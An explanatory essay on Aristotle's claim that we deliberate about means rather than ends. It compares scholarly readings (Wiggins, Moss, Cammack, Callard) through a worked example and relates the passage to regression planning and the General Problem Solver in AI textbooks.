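# Can Reason Choose Ends? Goals, Deliberation and the Definition of Intelligence

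## What are ends, means and deliberation, and what exactly is in question?

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, quotes this as an early answer to the question of what intelligence is, and takes from it the idea that an action is intelligent if the agent can expect it to achieve the agent's objectives. Philosophers of practical reason have long disputed whether we can also reason about the objectives themselves.

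Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the general human capacity to settle, by reflection, what to do. The dispute about how far this capacity extends is hard to follow without fixed terms, and one example will illustrate them all. Ruth is twenty-seven, works as a technician in a hospital laboratory, and is deciding whether to train as a doctor. Aristotle's example was a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal. Ruth is at an earlier stage, because she has not yet decided whether to make healing her work.

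### Ends and means

An end is what an agent acts for. AI researchers usually call it a "goal" or "objective". Ruth has dozens of ends, from catching the early bus to passing a chemistry exam to looking after sick people. She wants to pass the exam only because medical schools require it, and she would stop studying if they didn't. But looking after sick people is a final end for her, which means she pursues it for its own sake and not only for something further. It is still a final end if she also expects a medical career to please her mother. A final end need not be the last in time or the most important, and a person can have several that conflict, as Ruth's wish to look after the sick conflicts with her wish to be at home when her son goes to bed.

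The English word "means" mostly suggests causes. The chemistry exam, the student loan and the move to another city are instrumental means, which help to bring the end about. A constitutive means is part of the end, or counts as achieving it. When Ruth, ten years on, patiently explains a diagnosis to a frightened man, she is already giving good care of the sick. The same act can also be an instrumental means, if the explanation makes him likelier to take his tablets. In the first book of the same treatise, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products apart from the activity, as a ship is the product of shipbuilding. In the sixth, he adds that making has an end other than itself, while good action is its own end. His distinction is between kinds of ends rather than kinds of means, so it corresponds only loosely to this one, but he too thinks that one can act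 for an end that is not a later effect of the action.

This affects the whole dispute, because finding the constitutive means to an end looks much like finding out what the end is. Suppose Ruth asks what looking after the sick would consist of for her. It might be surgery, a village practice, or perhaps nursing, which she has never considered. We could describe her as reasoning about means or about her end. So a philosopher who says we reason only about means, but counts constitutive means among them, concedes far more to reasoning about ends than one who counts only causes.

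### Deliberation

Deliberation is reasoning about what to do among things in one's power. Aristotle points out that nobody deliberates about the solstices, or about whether the diagonal of a square is commensurable with its side, and that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Even among things in our power, he says, we deliberate only where we have doubt. We do not deliberate about how to write the letters of the alphabet, and we deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because people have worked out navigation less exactly. In his view, all deliberation is inquiry, but some inquiry, such as mathematics, is not deliberation.

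Ruth can deliberate about whether to apply, but not about whether her grandfather, who was a doctor, had a good life. She can still reason about that question, and her conclusion may influence her when she fills in the form. "Nobody deliberates about this" is therefore a weaker claim than "nobody can reason about this".

### Utility functions, and two ideas of rationality

Where philosophers speak of ends, economists and AI researchers often use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how strongly an agent prefers it. A plain goal only sorts outcomes into those that achieve it and those that do not. Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook, point out what this leaves open: what to do when several actions would achieve the goal, or when none would achieve it completely. Decision theory fills the gap by combining utilities with probabilities.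 The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every outcome *o* that might follow, of the probability of the outcome times its utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose Ruth assigns a utility of 100 to practising as a doctor, 60 to staying in the laboratory and 0 to leaving medical school halfway with debts. If she puts her chance of finishing at 0.7, training has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, against 60 for staying, so according to the theory she should train. If she put it below 0.6, she should stay. She could double every number, or add ten to each, without changing which option has the higher expected utility, because the numbers represent only her preferences. They don't show why she ranks the outcomes as she does, or which of them she wants for its own sake.

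Some sets of preferences fit no utility function. If Ruth preferred medicine to the laboratory, the laboratory to teaching, and teaching to medicine, no assignment of numbers to the three options would match her preferences. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that decision theory can criticise an agent for having such preferences without finding fault with any one of them.

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to the ends one has. Substantive rationality also requires that the ends be good or well supported. Suppose an applicant in Ruth's year wants to be a doctor solely to get access to drugs. He finds the shortest course and the most carelessly run hospital, and he passes everything. He has so far made no mistake by the instrumental standard. On the substantive view, his reasoning has already gone wrong, quite apart from the law. Others will say that he reasons perfectly well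 but is dangerous. *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, from Ethics in AI at Oxford, uses the substantive conception, describing reason as regulating choices by rational judgments about "both means and ends".

Wallace and Kiesewetter use a related pair of terms: "structural" requirements concern how a person's attitudes cohere with one another, and "substantive" requirements concern the reasons there are for those attitudes. The requirement to take the means to one's ends is one of several structural requirements. Rationality also differs from success. If Ruth picks a medical school that closes without warning in her second year, she was unlucky, but her choice was still rational given what she could have known.

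Part of this vocabulary comes from the sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* he called an action instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when people use their expectations about things and other people to attain ends they have calculated, and value-rational (*wertrational*) when they act from a conscious belief that some conduct has value for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. Ruth acts instrumentally when she compares schools by fees and pass rates. If she sits up all night with a dying stranger because she believes nobody should die alone, her action is value-rational. Weber was classifying how people act, so an action can be value-rational in his sense even if the value behind it is bad. Value rationality is therefore not the same as substantive rationality.

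### Four questions in one

"Can reason choose ends?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Can reasoning evaluate an end, and find it worth having or not?
2. Can reasoning change an end, so that the agent afterwards acts for something else?
3. Can reasoning choose a final end with no prior end to guide it?
4. Does rationality require any of this?

Ruth might evaluate an end against her other ends or against a standard independent of them. Wallace and Kiesewetter give an example of the first, a desire for leisure that would frustrate the professional success a person cares about more. Philosophers who think that nothing outside a person's own ends can count against them can still accept this kind of criticism. They deny that Ruth could find fault with an end without appealing to another of her ends.

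Changing an end is different from judging whether it is good. Suppose Ruth intends to become a doctor and knows that she must sit an admissions test, but does not intend to sit it. Her attitudes do not fit together. On one widely discussed reading of the instrumental requirement, as Wallace and Kiesewetter explain it, she can fix this by either sitting the test or giving up the end. If she gives it up, she has reasoned herself out of an end without judging whether it was good. Thinking can also cause someone to lose an end without reasoning their way out of it, as when Ruth thinks about medicine until four in the morning, gets a migraine, and afterwards cannot picture a hospital without nausea.

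The dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* offers a more promising candidate. It argues that by learning what the objects of our desires really are, we can discover that they are incompatible, in a way that rationally requires us to revise those desires. Clarifying a vague end is a borderline case. Many people want to be loyal friends, or to succeed in their work, without a clear idea of what either involves. If Ruth works out what she means by looking after the sick, people who agree about everything she did may still disagree about whether she changed her end or only understood it better.

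Choosing a final end without relying on a prior one is much harder to find in ordinary life. Ruth may say that she chose medicine as something to care about for itself, but when asked why, she will usually mention an older end, such as being useful or having work that would never bore her. The question is whether she could have reasoned her way to caring about the sick if nothing she already cared about had supported it. One can consistently think that reasoning evaluates and changes ends but always starts from an existing one.

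The question about requirements concerns what a rational agent must do or be, and the other three concern what reasoning can do. Ruth's brother became an accountant at eighteen, does the job well and has never wondered about it. He may be able to examine his ends, but is he less rational for not having done so? Perhaps rationality requires good ends but doesn't require examining them. He might then meet the requirement by luck, having picked up decent ends from his family. Someone could hold that view and still deny that anybody ever acquires an end by reasoning.

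### Reflecting, being moved and being right

On Sunday evening Ruth thinks hard about her motives and concludes that she wants to be a doctor mainly to outshine her sister, which is a poor reason for six years of study. On Monday she posts the application. Reflecting on her end has not changed what she does. Wallace and Kiesewetter give a milder example, in which a person reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they ought to go back to their conference paper. The traditional name for this is akrasia, or weakness of will. Another encyclopedia entry titled *Practical Reason* divides its subject into the corresponding questions of whether reason is ever a genuine source of considerations for or against conduct, and how far such considerations can affect what one does.

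Philosophers disagree about whether being moved to act is part of reasoning or comes after it. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a narrow conception, on which practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do. On this view, Ruth finished reasoning on Sunday, and her failure on Monday was not a failure of reasoning. On a broader conception, reasoning ends in an intention, and on the broadest, it ends in the action itself. On either of these views, Ruth stopped before her reasoning was complete. Wallace and Kiesewetter suggest that all sides should accept that practical reason includes some capacity to modify intentions. Philosophers still disagree about whether we exercise that capacity by reasoning or in some other way.

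Suppose instead that on Monday she tears up the form. Her reflection has moved her to act, but she may still be wrong. Perhaps rivalry got her started but the patients would have kept her going, or perhaps she was tired and gave one bad memory too much weight. Philosophers disagree about what being right would amount to. Realists hold that there are facts, prior to our deliberations, about what we have reason to do, and that Ruth can get them right or wrong. Expressivists hold that a judgment such as hers expresses a desire or a plan rather than describing a fact, so they need a different account of her mistake.

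### Given, fixed and beyond criticism

An end is given when a piece of reasoning starts from it and does not produce it. The same end can therefore be given on one occasion and not on another. When a patient walks in, Ruth, a doctor, takes treating him as given, though she may have spent a year of her twenties arriving at that end.

A fixed end is one that does not change. Many given ends are not fixed. Ruth's hunger gives her an end every lunchtime, for example, but she no longer has it by two o'clock. An end can be fixed without being given, as when someone takes a vow after long thought and keeps it until death. "Fixed" also has a weaker sense, which causes confusion. Computing an expected utility requires holding the utilities fixed during the calculation, but they may change afterwards. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe two versions of the maximising view that differ on this point, one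 counting only the preferences a person has while deliberating and the other counting all the preferences of a lifetime.

An end is beyond criticism if no reasoning could count against it. This is a much larger claim than the other two, and neither entails it. A prejudice that Ruth absorbed as a child is given and may stay with her for life, but she can still come to see that it is baseless. A liking for pistachio ice cream may well be beyond criticism, yet it can vanish over a summer. Aristotle says that the doctor, the orator and the statesman "assume the end", which means they treat it as given. Those words alone leave open whether he also thought it fixed or beyond criticism.

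## What did Aristotle mean by saying that we do not deliberate about ends?

The sentence Stuart Russell quotes comes from book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.3), where Aristotle considers what sorts of things people deliberate about. People often quote it without the lines that follow, which describe step by step how a person deliberates. Much of the disagreement about the sentence is over whether those lines describe practical thinking in general or only the thinking of a skilled worker on the job.

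### From the end back to the first step

Each of Aristotle's three experts takes his end as given, whether that is to heal, to persuade or to produce law and order, and asks how to reach it. If several ways would work, he asks which is easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks what would bring it about, then what would bring about that earlier step, and so on until he reaches something he can do himself. He starts with that step, although he discovered it last. If he finds that a step is impossible, for example because it takes money he cannot get, he gives up. What his friends could do for him counts as possible, since he is the one who gets them to act.

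Aristotle gives an example of such a search in the *Metaphysics*. A doctor reasons that the patient will be healthy if his body is in an even state, and that it will be in an even state if it is warm. The doctor can warm it by rubbing, so he stops thinking and starts to rub.

In III.3 Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a figure. According to a note in one English edition of Aristotle, the geometer assumes that he has already drawn the figure he wants, asks what conditions it implies, and continues until he reaches something he knows how to draw. For example, to draw a square with its corners on a given circle, he first imagines the square already there. Each corner is a right angle, so each diagonal of the square must be a diameter of the circle, and the diagonals of a square cross at right angles. He therefore needs two perpendicular diameters, which he can draw. He draws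 these first, although they came last in his analysis, and then joins their four ends.

Aristotle's first audience may have understood the comparison with geometry slightly differently. *The geometric imagination of the deliberating man* connects it with procedures, common in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, for cutting figures into pieces and reassembling them. If Aristotle had those procedures in mind, his deliberator may be dividing the end into parts as well as tracing its causes.

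Aristotle says that we also do not deliberate about particular facts, such as whether this is bread or whether it is properly baked. We perceive such things, and if we deliberated about them too, we would go on for ever. Nobody takes him to mean that we cannot know whether bread is baked, or that one opinion about it is as good as another. So the chapter itself gives an example of something we do not deliberate about but can still get right in some other way.

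The philosopher Agnes Callard centres her account on Aristotle's comparison with geometry. Aristotle's deliberator, as she reads him, holds the end fixed and derives an action from it, immersed in the work as a geometer is. Philosophers today, she writes, mostly think of deliberation as checking whether a proposed action is morally acceptable or whether there is a better one. She also distinguishes constructing a square from drawing one. Anyone with a steady hand can draw four lines in a circle that look like a square, but the geometer must follow the rules of geometry at each step. Likewise, a person pursuing health or wealth must bring it about in a way that leaves it good for him. If he gets rich by swindling his brother, the money is no longer a good for him. Good character keeps him from such routes, so on her reading Aristotle thinks that only good people deliberate well. Her Aristotle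 agrees with David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions, that we cannot reason about the end while deliberating, but Hume did not make good reasoning depend on good character.

One passage in the sixth book strongly supports Callard. Aristotle says that a clever bad man will work out how to get what he has set himself to get, and so in a sense "will have deliberated correctly". But Aristotle refuses to call this excellence in deliberation, because the man has got himself a great evil. III.3 fits less well with her claim that nothing evaluative goes on, because a deliberator with several routes open compares them. In Ross's translation, he looks for the route that works "most easily and best". Terence Irwin's translation has "most easily and most finely", which is closer to the Greek, since the adverb comes from a word for what is admirable or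 noble. Irwin's wording suits Callard's point about how one reaches the end, but it still sounds like weighing alternatives.

### What the word "means" leaves out

Ross's "means" translates *ta pros ta telē*, literally "the things toward the ends". The preposition *pros* can mean "toward", "with a view to" or "in relation to", so the phrase can cover constitutive means as easily as instrumental ones. For a pianist, practising scales and playing a sonata's slow movement quietly are both "toward" playing the sonata well, but in ordinary English only the scales are a means. Irwin's translation, "what promotes ends", avoids the noun but not the difficulty, because to promote something is usually to help cause it. Irwin also writes "ways and means" two sentences later, where the Greek has "how and through what". The Greek wording allows for deliberation about the parts of an end, but translation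 alone cannot settle whether Aristotle meant to include them.

The translations also differ on a smaller point that matters nearly as much, which is who does not deliberate about ends. After mentioning the statesman, Ross writes "nor does any one else deliberate about his end", which seems to cover everyone. Irwin writes "any other [expert] about the end [that his science aims at]", where the brackets mark his additions. The Greek is only "nor does any of the rest about the end". If "the rest" are other people with a craft, Aristotle is describing deliberation within a craft, and he has not yet said anything about Ruth, who is deciding whether to enter one.

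A remark in III.3 hints that Aristotle did have crafts in mind. He says that actions are for the sake of things other than themselves, which is true of boat-building. But he also holds that good action is its own end, so he can hardly have meant the remark to apply to every action.

### The passages that do not fit together easily

Some other passages in the *Ethics* seem to support III.3, and others seem to weaken it. In III.2 Aristotle separates wish, which is mainly for the end, from decision (*prohairesis*, Ross's "choice"), which concerns the things that promote it. We can wish for immortality, or for some athlete to win, though we can do nothing about either. We wish to be healthy and decide to do what will make us so. We also wish to be happy, but he thinks it would be odd to say we decide to be. "Happiness" here translates *eudaimonia*, which means living well over a whole life rather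 than feeling cheerful.

Aristotle is blunter in two later passages. In VI.12 he says that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom makes the things toward it right. In VII.8 he compares ends to the starting assumptions of mathematics and says that reasoning does not teach us the starting points in either case. For action, he says, virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit, teaches us to think correctly about the starting point. "Virtue" here means virtue of character, such as courage or generosity, which people acquire more by practice than by argument.

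But in VI.5 Aristotle says that a person of practical wisdom deliberates well about what contributes to "the good life in general", not just to limited goods like health or strength. In VI.7 he adds that the person who is without qualification good at deliberating aims, by calculation, at the best thing a human being can achieve in action. A person could hardly do this without thinking about what a good life is.

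Scholars have debated the grammar of a passage in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.9. In Ross's translation, good deliberation is correctness about what conduces to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". The Greek pronoun translated as "which" can refer either to "the end" or to "what conduces to the end", since both are neuter. An older translator chose the end, and wrote of "that end of which prudence has a true conception". On that reading, practical wisdom, an intellectual virtue, grasps the end. On the other, it grasps what leads to the end, and something else may supply the end itself.

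### Working out what the end consists in

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), the philosopher David Wiggins reads the phrase "toward the end" as covering both instrumental and constitutive means. A cloak is toward keeping warm because it causes warmth, but a thing can also be toward an end because its existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization" of that end. Aristotle supports this reading in the *Metaphysics*, where he says that the warmth the doctor produces is either a part of health or leads to something that is a part of it. He thus places causes and constituents in one chain.

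Wiggins argues that people rarely begin with a definite end. They want a good life, a satisfying profession or an amusing evening, but have trouble seeing what would count as one. Until they know that, they cannot look for the means to it. On this account, most serious deliberation is a search for the best specification of an end, and philosophers have since built theories of specification that do not depend on Aristotle. Irwin concluded in 1975 that practical intelligence is concerned with ends insofar as it is concerned with their constituents. John Cooper took a similar view that year, as Martha Nussbaum did later.

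Wiggins also argues from the start of III.2, where Aristotle says that decision shows the difference between characters better than actions do. Wiggins thinks decisions show who is good or bad because a self-indulgent man's decisions reveal his misconceptions of the end. If decisions concerned only efficient routes to an end, they would show who was clever instead. The philosopher Daniel Russell (2014) takes a related view of practical wisdom, describing it as a family of skills for finding what would be beneficial here and now. These are just the skills one would need "to make an indeterminate end more determinate".

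The best support for this reading is VI.5, which discusses deliberation about the good life as a whole. The hardest passage for it is VI.12, where Aristotle makes virtue responsible for the goal and practical wisdom responsible only for the things toward it. Defenders of Wiggins's reading can answer that virtue directs a person to living well in broad terms, and practical wisdom works out what living well involves. This is a possible interpretation of the passage, though Aristotle does not explicitly draw the line there.

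In a reply to Wiggins, *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Crifasi (1998) objects to a consequence of the view that the virtues are parts of happiness. Since happiness serves no further end, two virtues that conflict have no common end by which to settle the matter. Ruth the doctor may find that honesty and kindness require different answers when a dying patient asks if he will see the spring. Wiggins would have her rely on "situational appreciation", a trained sense of what the case calls for. Crifasi prefers to say that ends are not subject to deliberation, but that practical wisdom still determines how, and whether, one acts on a virtue in the circumstances. It is not obvious that this helps Ruth much, since she still has to judge what to say to him.

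### Ends held fixed for the length of a consultation

A more modest explanation is that an end is fixed only while we are deliberating about how to reach it. As J. L. Ackrill put it, any particular piece of deliberation must take some good or aim for granted. A doctor takes healing as given while treating a patient, but she can later ask whether to go on practising.

This reading explains the examples very well, since all three are people at work, and it fits the statement that they "assume" the end. Many who hold it also think that we deliberate about constituents, and the two ideas support each other. The passage that is hardest to reconcile with this reading is the end of III.3, where Aristotle writes that "the end cannot be a subject of deliberation", because nothing in the wording restricts this to the present occasion.

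It also does not extend to the highest end. If Ruth deliberates about whether to practise medicine, she must be taking some other end for granted, perhaps a useful life. She can later examine that end by asking whether it contributes to living well, or happiness. But she cannot examine happiness by asking what it contributes to, because for Aristotle there is no further end. He says in I.2 that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and futile". If Ruth can deliberate about happiness at all, she must be asking what it consists in, which is the kind of deliberation Wiggins describes.

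### Character supplies the goal

In *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), Jessica Moss argues that we should take Aristotle literally when he says in VI.12 that virtue of character sets the goal and practical wisdom works out what contributes to it. Virtue of character is a trained condition of the part of the soul that feels and desires. On her reading, our knowledge of the good begins with perceiving some things as good and others as bad, and intellect gives us no separate access to it. Practical wisdom therefore does not require a theory of happiness reached by reflection.

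Moss's best texts are VII.8 and VI.12, but Book I also fits her reading. In Book I, Aristotle says that students of ethics must have been brought up well, because they need to start from the belief that certain things are fine or just, even if they cannot yet say why. Someone well brought up "has the beginnings, or can easily acquire them". A young man who follows his feelings will get nothing from the lectures. Moss can also point to VI.5, where Aristotle explains that pleasure and pain spoil a person's judgment about what to do, though not his judgment about the angles of a triangle. Someone corrupted by them no longer sees what he ought to be acting for.

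The clause in VI.9 is the hardest text for her if it means that practical wisdom grasps the end. She can accept that reading, provided that practical wisdom first gets the end from virtue. Other critics point to the argument in I.7, where Aristotle reasons from what is distinctive of human beings to the conclusion that the human good is activity of the soul in accord with virtue. If reason can establish that, why can't it help determine what we aim at? A possible reply is that someone can follow the argument and agree with its conclusion without coming to want that good, and so remain a glutton.

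Readers have also worried that this interpretation seems to bring Aristotle close to Hume, with desire setting ends and reason serving them. The resemblance is limited, because for Moss's Aristotle a goal can be correct or mistaken, and habit can train desire toward the correct one. *En torno al problema de que "no deliberamos sobre los fines"* (Novoa Artigas, 2015) lists a practical worry among the puzzles that Aristotle's sentence creates. If character determines how the end appears, someone who is not yet good cannot see the true good and has no way to start improving. Aristotle answers a version of this in III.5. He argues that we are in some way responsible for our characters, because our actions formed them, and so we are in some way responsible for how the end appears to us. He does not suggest that changing them is easy, and he compares a formed character to a thrown stone, which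 the thrower was free not to throw but cannot call back.

### Cammack's objection

In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, Daniela Cammack (2013) argues that attempts to distance Aristotle from Hume have misread both "deliberation" and "ends". She accepts Aristotle's denial at face value but rejects the conclusion that our ends are irrational. On her reading, Aristotle did not mean that we choose our ends without reason, because he did not think we choose them at all.

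Cammack first objects to the idea that "things toward the end" include working out what is to count as the end. If they did, "deliberating about the end" would have no separate meaning, and Aristotle would lose a distinction he depends on throughout his ethics. Cammack lists seven places besides the famous one where he denies that we deliberate about ends, spread over the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the *Eudemian Ethics* and the *Rhetoric*. Two of the seven are in VI.7 and VI.9, chapters her opponents also appeal to, which may make the count less convincing.

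Wiggins can partly answer the objection that the distinction is lost. A person can deliberate about what friendship consists in without ever deliberating about whether to want a good life. Something would then remain outside deliberation, though much less than Aristotle's sentence suggests when taken on its own.

Cammack next argues that Aristotle uses "deliberate" for only one kind of reasoning, in which someone chooses between at least two options and has the power to take any of them. Examples are an assembly debating war and peace, or a general deciding where to camp. When Aristotle describes his own inquiry into happiness, he uses verbs meaning "consider", "examine", "search for" or "define". Cammack reports that no phrase like "let us deliberate about happiness" occurs in his works or, to her knowledge, anywhere in surviving ancient Greek. On her view, we grasp ends through *nous*,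 or intellect, and she treats establishing our ultimate end as a theoretical task.

So far this leaves open the possibility that we might reason about ends under another name. She then argues that we do not deliberate about ends because they are not in our power. We deliberate about the same kinds of things we decide on, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle says that nobody decides to be healthy, but only to walk or sit down for the sake of health. She argues that English readers miss how consistent he is because translators use "choose" for two different verbs. One means to decide on one thing before another. The other, which he uses for ends, can mean simply to pursue or take, and does not imply that there were alternatives.

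One objection is that people constantly deliberate about ends. They ask whether to go for a walk, for example, and the walk is the end for which they put on their shoes. Cammack replies that we should ask what each end is the end of. Aristotle usually assigns ends to actions and crafts, so health is the end of walking and healing is the end of medicine. The only ends he assigns directly to human beings are happiness and its constituents, and the only end he assigns to a practitioner of a craft is the end of that craft. Everything else is a means from the agent's point of view, so Ruth can still deliberate about a wide range of things, including the walk, the exam and the career.

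On the usual account, Ruth will not deliberate about healing, because she decided on it when she became a doctor. Cammack says that this confuses the end of medicine with Ruth's end in taking it up. The end of medicine is healing whether or not she ever applies, but she applies in pursuit of a flourishing life, and medicine may bring her knowledge, honour and an income. She chooses healing only in the sense that she chooses medicine. Cammack thinks a person whose end in life really was healing would strike us as a monomaniac.

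In Cammack's account, some of the ends we do not choose come from nature, which makes us pursue happiness and makes its constituents seem good to us. A life without friendship, for example, would be poorer whatever we decided. Bad people share these ends, but they go wrong at first by taking pleasant shortcuts, and later by chasing wealth or pleasure as if one could not have too much of it. Other ends, such as the purpose of medicine, come from language and politics. No single doctor can decide that medicine is for preparing tax returns, but a community can deliberate about whether its purpose includes assisted suicide or cosmetic surgery, and can settle the matter by law.

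Cammack applies the point about language to Wiggins's example of an amusing evening, where she seems less convincing. She says that a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are three means to an amusing evening, and that nobody needs a private definition of the phrase to turn one down. That is true, but Wiggins's question was not about what the phrase means. Someone can understand it perfectly and still have no idea what would amuse her tonight, and finding out is different from looking for the quickest way to reach a goal she has already chosen.

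Her last argument is that acting for a reason requires something we did not choose. If we could revise every end at will, then each thing we did would rest on a further choice, and the last choice would rest only on whim. The interpreters who wanted to separate Aristotle's view from Hume's would therefore have made it Humean. This is a good argument that at least one end must be unchosen, but Wiggins can accept that, since on his account too a person starts from wanting to live well. It does not show that the constituents of happiness must also be unchosen.

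Novoa Artigas agrees with Cammack that we cannot help wanting to live well, but he denies that finding out what this involves is a theoretical task. For Aristotle, theoretical reason deals with what cannot be otherwise, whereas the human good can fail to come about, and often does. In VI.7 Aristotle contrasts practical wisdom, which is about human affairs, with the wisdom of a man like Thales, who could know a great deal and take no interest in what was good for him. Novoa Artigas doubts that anyone can be so detached when asking how to live, because the answers are possibilities for the person asking. He distinguishes two stages in making the end definite. We go from "living well" to general contents such as friends, virtue or contemplation, and from there to what living well means here and now. He would count both stages as deliberation. *The Good and Human Motivation*, a study of Aristotle's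 ethics, also argues that his theory requires a very broad notion of deliberation.

### Ruth's question

At twenty-seven, with the form in front of her, Ruth wants to know what living well requires of her, and in particular whether outdoing her sister is any part of it. All these interpreters would agree that she can deliberate about the loan, the admissions test and who will put her son to bed.

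If Wiggins is right, she can deliberate about the rivalry as well. She can ask whether outdoing her sister would make her life any better, compare that life with one in which she looks after patients and is sometimes home by seven, and arrive at a more definite idea of what she wants. If Aristotle meant only that the end stays fixed within a particular deliberation, she can do this tonight because she is not yet a doctor at work, and treat the matter as settled when she compares medical schools tomorrow.

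On Moss's reading, Aristotle would be less hopeful that Ruth could change her view of rivalry in an evening. Whether rivalry seems splendid or petty to her depends on what she has learned to enjoy and be ashamed of. If she grew up with parents who read out the marks at dinner, an hour's thought will probably not change how she sees winning. A few years of working beside generous people might, and then she could reason well about what to do.

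On Cammack's reading, Ruth would spend part of the evening doing philosophy and part deliberating. She is doing philosophy when she asks whether honour belongs to a flourishing life and how it compares with virtue, because she can think about those questions but can't settle them by choosing. She is deliberating, about means, when she asks whether to be a doctor or stay in the laboratory. On Callard's reading, Ruth would not examine her end at all while she deliberated. She would look for a way to bring about a good life without spoiling it, and her character would have to rule out options such as getting a place by spreading a story about another candidate.

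Wiggins and Cammack both allow Ruth to think about what a good life contains, but they disagree about more than wording. For Cammack, the constituents of happiness are the same for everyone, and Ruth's circumstances bear only on the means. Wiggins can say that two sensible people might specify a good life differently without either being mistaken.

### How much Aristotle settled

In the terms set out earlier, Aristotle clearly thought that an end is given in any particular deliberation. But he thought people's ideas of their ultimate end can change, since he remarks in I.4 that the same man often calls happiness health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. He also thought these ideas could be criticised. In I.5 he argues that honour cannot be the good, because it depends more on those who give it than on the person who gets it, and that wealth cannot be, because we want it only for what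 it buys. Since Aristotle reasons about ends in Book I, III.3 should not be read as showing that reason cannot assess them.

Aristotle also clearly did not think that people decide to want to live well, and he thought bad habits could hide from a person what was worth wanting. It is less certain whether working out what a good life consists of counts as deliberation. VI.5 suggests that it does, but Aristotle's choice of verbs suggests otherwise. The larger uncertainty is how much such thinking can help someone who was badly brought up. In VII.8 Aristotle says that virtue teaches the starting points, but he does not say how far argument might help a person who lacks virtue. Instead, in I.4 he quotes Hesiod, who calls a man useless if he neither understands for himself nor takes to heart what others tell him.

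## What did AI researchers take from Aristotle's sentence?

In the fourth and latest edition (2020) of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Aristotle's sentence appears in a short history of the ideas behind AI, in the part on how knowledge leads to action. Russell and Norvig first quote his *De Motu Animalium*, where a man reasons that he needs a covering and that a cloak is a covering, and concludes that he has to make a cloak. They then quote III.3, where in their view Aristotle develops the thought by "suggesting an algorithm", a procedure definite enough for a machine to follow. They add that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon implemented it 2300 years later in a program called the General Problem Solver, and that we would now call the algorithm a "greedy regression planning system", with the word "greedy" new in this edition.

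These claims are about a procedure. Russell also claims, in his essay on the problem of control, that Aristotle's sentence describes what intelligence is, and that claim needs separate support.

### Searching backwards from health

"Regression" here means working backwards from a goal. A planning program needs a description of every action available to it. In STRIPS, a standard format that Spector explains for students in *Planning*, the description lists what must be true before the action, what the action makes true and what it makes false. One of his examples is eating macaroni, which requires macaroni and hunger, puts macaroni in the stomach, and removes the hunger and the macaroni.

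Suppose the program wants a set of conditions *g*. It picks an action *a* that would supply at least one of them and destroy none, and works out what would have to be true just before that action:

*g*′ = (*g* − Add(*a*)) ∪ Pre(*a*)

The procedure removes from the goal the conditions that the action brings about and adds the conditions that the action requires. It then treats the new set of conditions as its goal and repeats the step until they are all already true.

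Aristotle's doctor in the *Metaphysics*, who reasons from health back to rubbing, fits this pattern well:

| Condition wanted | What would produce it | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is healthy | An even state restores health | The body is in an even state |
| The body is in an even state | Warmth makes the body even | The body is warm |
| The body is warm | Rubbing | A doctor with his hands free |

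The doctor's hands are free, so the search stops and he starts to rub. Only the last row describes an action he takes. The other two describe what happens in the body once it is warm, but a programmer would have to enter them as actions too.

The formula also works the same way whether warmth causes health or is part of it, a question Aristotle leaves open. So the dispute over whether "means" includes constitutive means does not count against the textbook's claim about the procedure. But somebody has to fill in the table before the search can start, and to write the first row they must first decide what health consists in, which Wiggins considered the difficult part of deliberation.

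If the doctor could also warm the patient with a hot bath, he would have to choose between means. In Ross's translation, which Calvin University prints beside the Greek in a computing exercise, people who see several means consider by which one the end is "most easily and best produced". Russell and Norvig's quotation leaves out the words about several means and reads only "and if it seems easily and best produced thereby". The omission matters because a few lines later they point out that goals alone do not tell us how to choose among several ways of achieving them. Aristotle had at least the beginning of an answer, though he does not explain what to do when the easiest way is not the best.

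In computing, a greedy method takes whichever option looks best at each step and never reverses that choice. If the bath looked best but there turned out to be no fuel, a greedy program would fail, although rubbing would have worked. Aristotle's deliberator also gives up when a step proves impossible, but Aristotle does not say in III.3 whether he tries the second-best route before giving up, as a sensible doctor would.

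### What the General Problem Solver did

Newell and Simon developed the General Problem Solver in 1957 with J. C. Shaw. In *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*, Norvig writes that they aimed to build a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Their method was means-ends analysis, which, according to Spector, they themselves traced to Aristotle.

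He quotes their illustration, in which a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what the father has and what he wants is distance, which his car can change. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but no one there knows he needs one, so he needs a telephone to tell them.

In means-ends analysis, as in III.3, whatever a step requires becomes the next thing to look for. But means-ends analysis chooses each step by comparing the present situation with the desired one, so the father's reasoning depends throughout on where he is and what is wrong with his car. The doctor, by contrast, can reason backward from health to rubbing before checking the state of the room.

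The program also handles time differently. In the version Spector sets out, it keeps a running description of the world and updates it as soon as an action's requirements are met, while the rest of the plan is still unfinished. It takes its goals one at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. If the program starts with the first goal, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It must then take A off B again so that it can put B on C. With no goals left on its list, it reports success, although A is on the table.

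Ruth wants to look after the sick and to be at home when her son goes to bed. A method that achieves one end at a time may undo the first while achieving the second. The doctor and the other experts in III.3 avoid this problem because each has only one end, so the chapter contains no advice about it.

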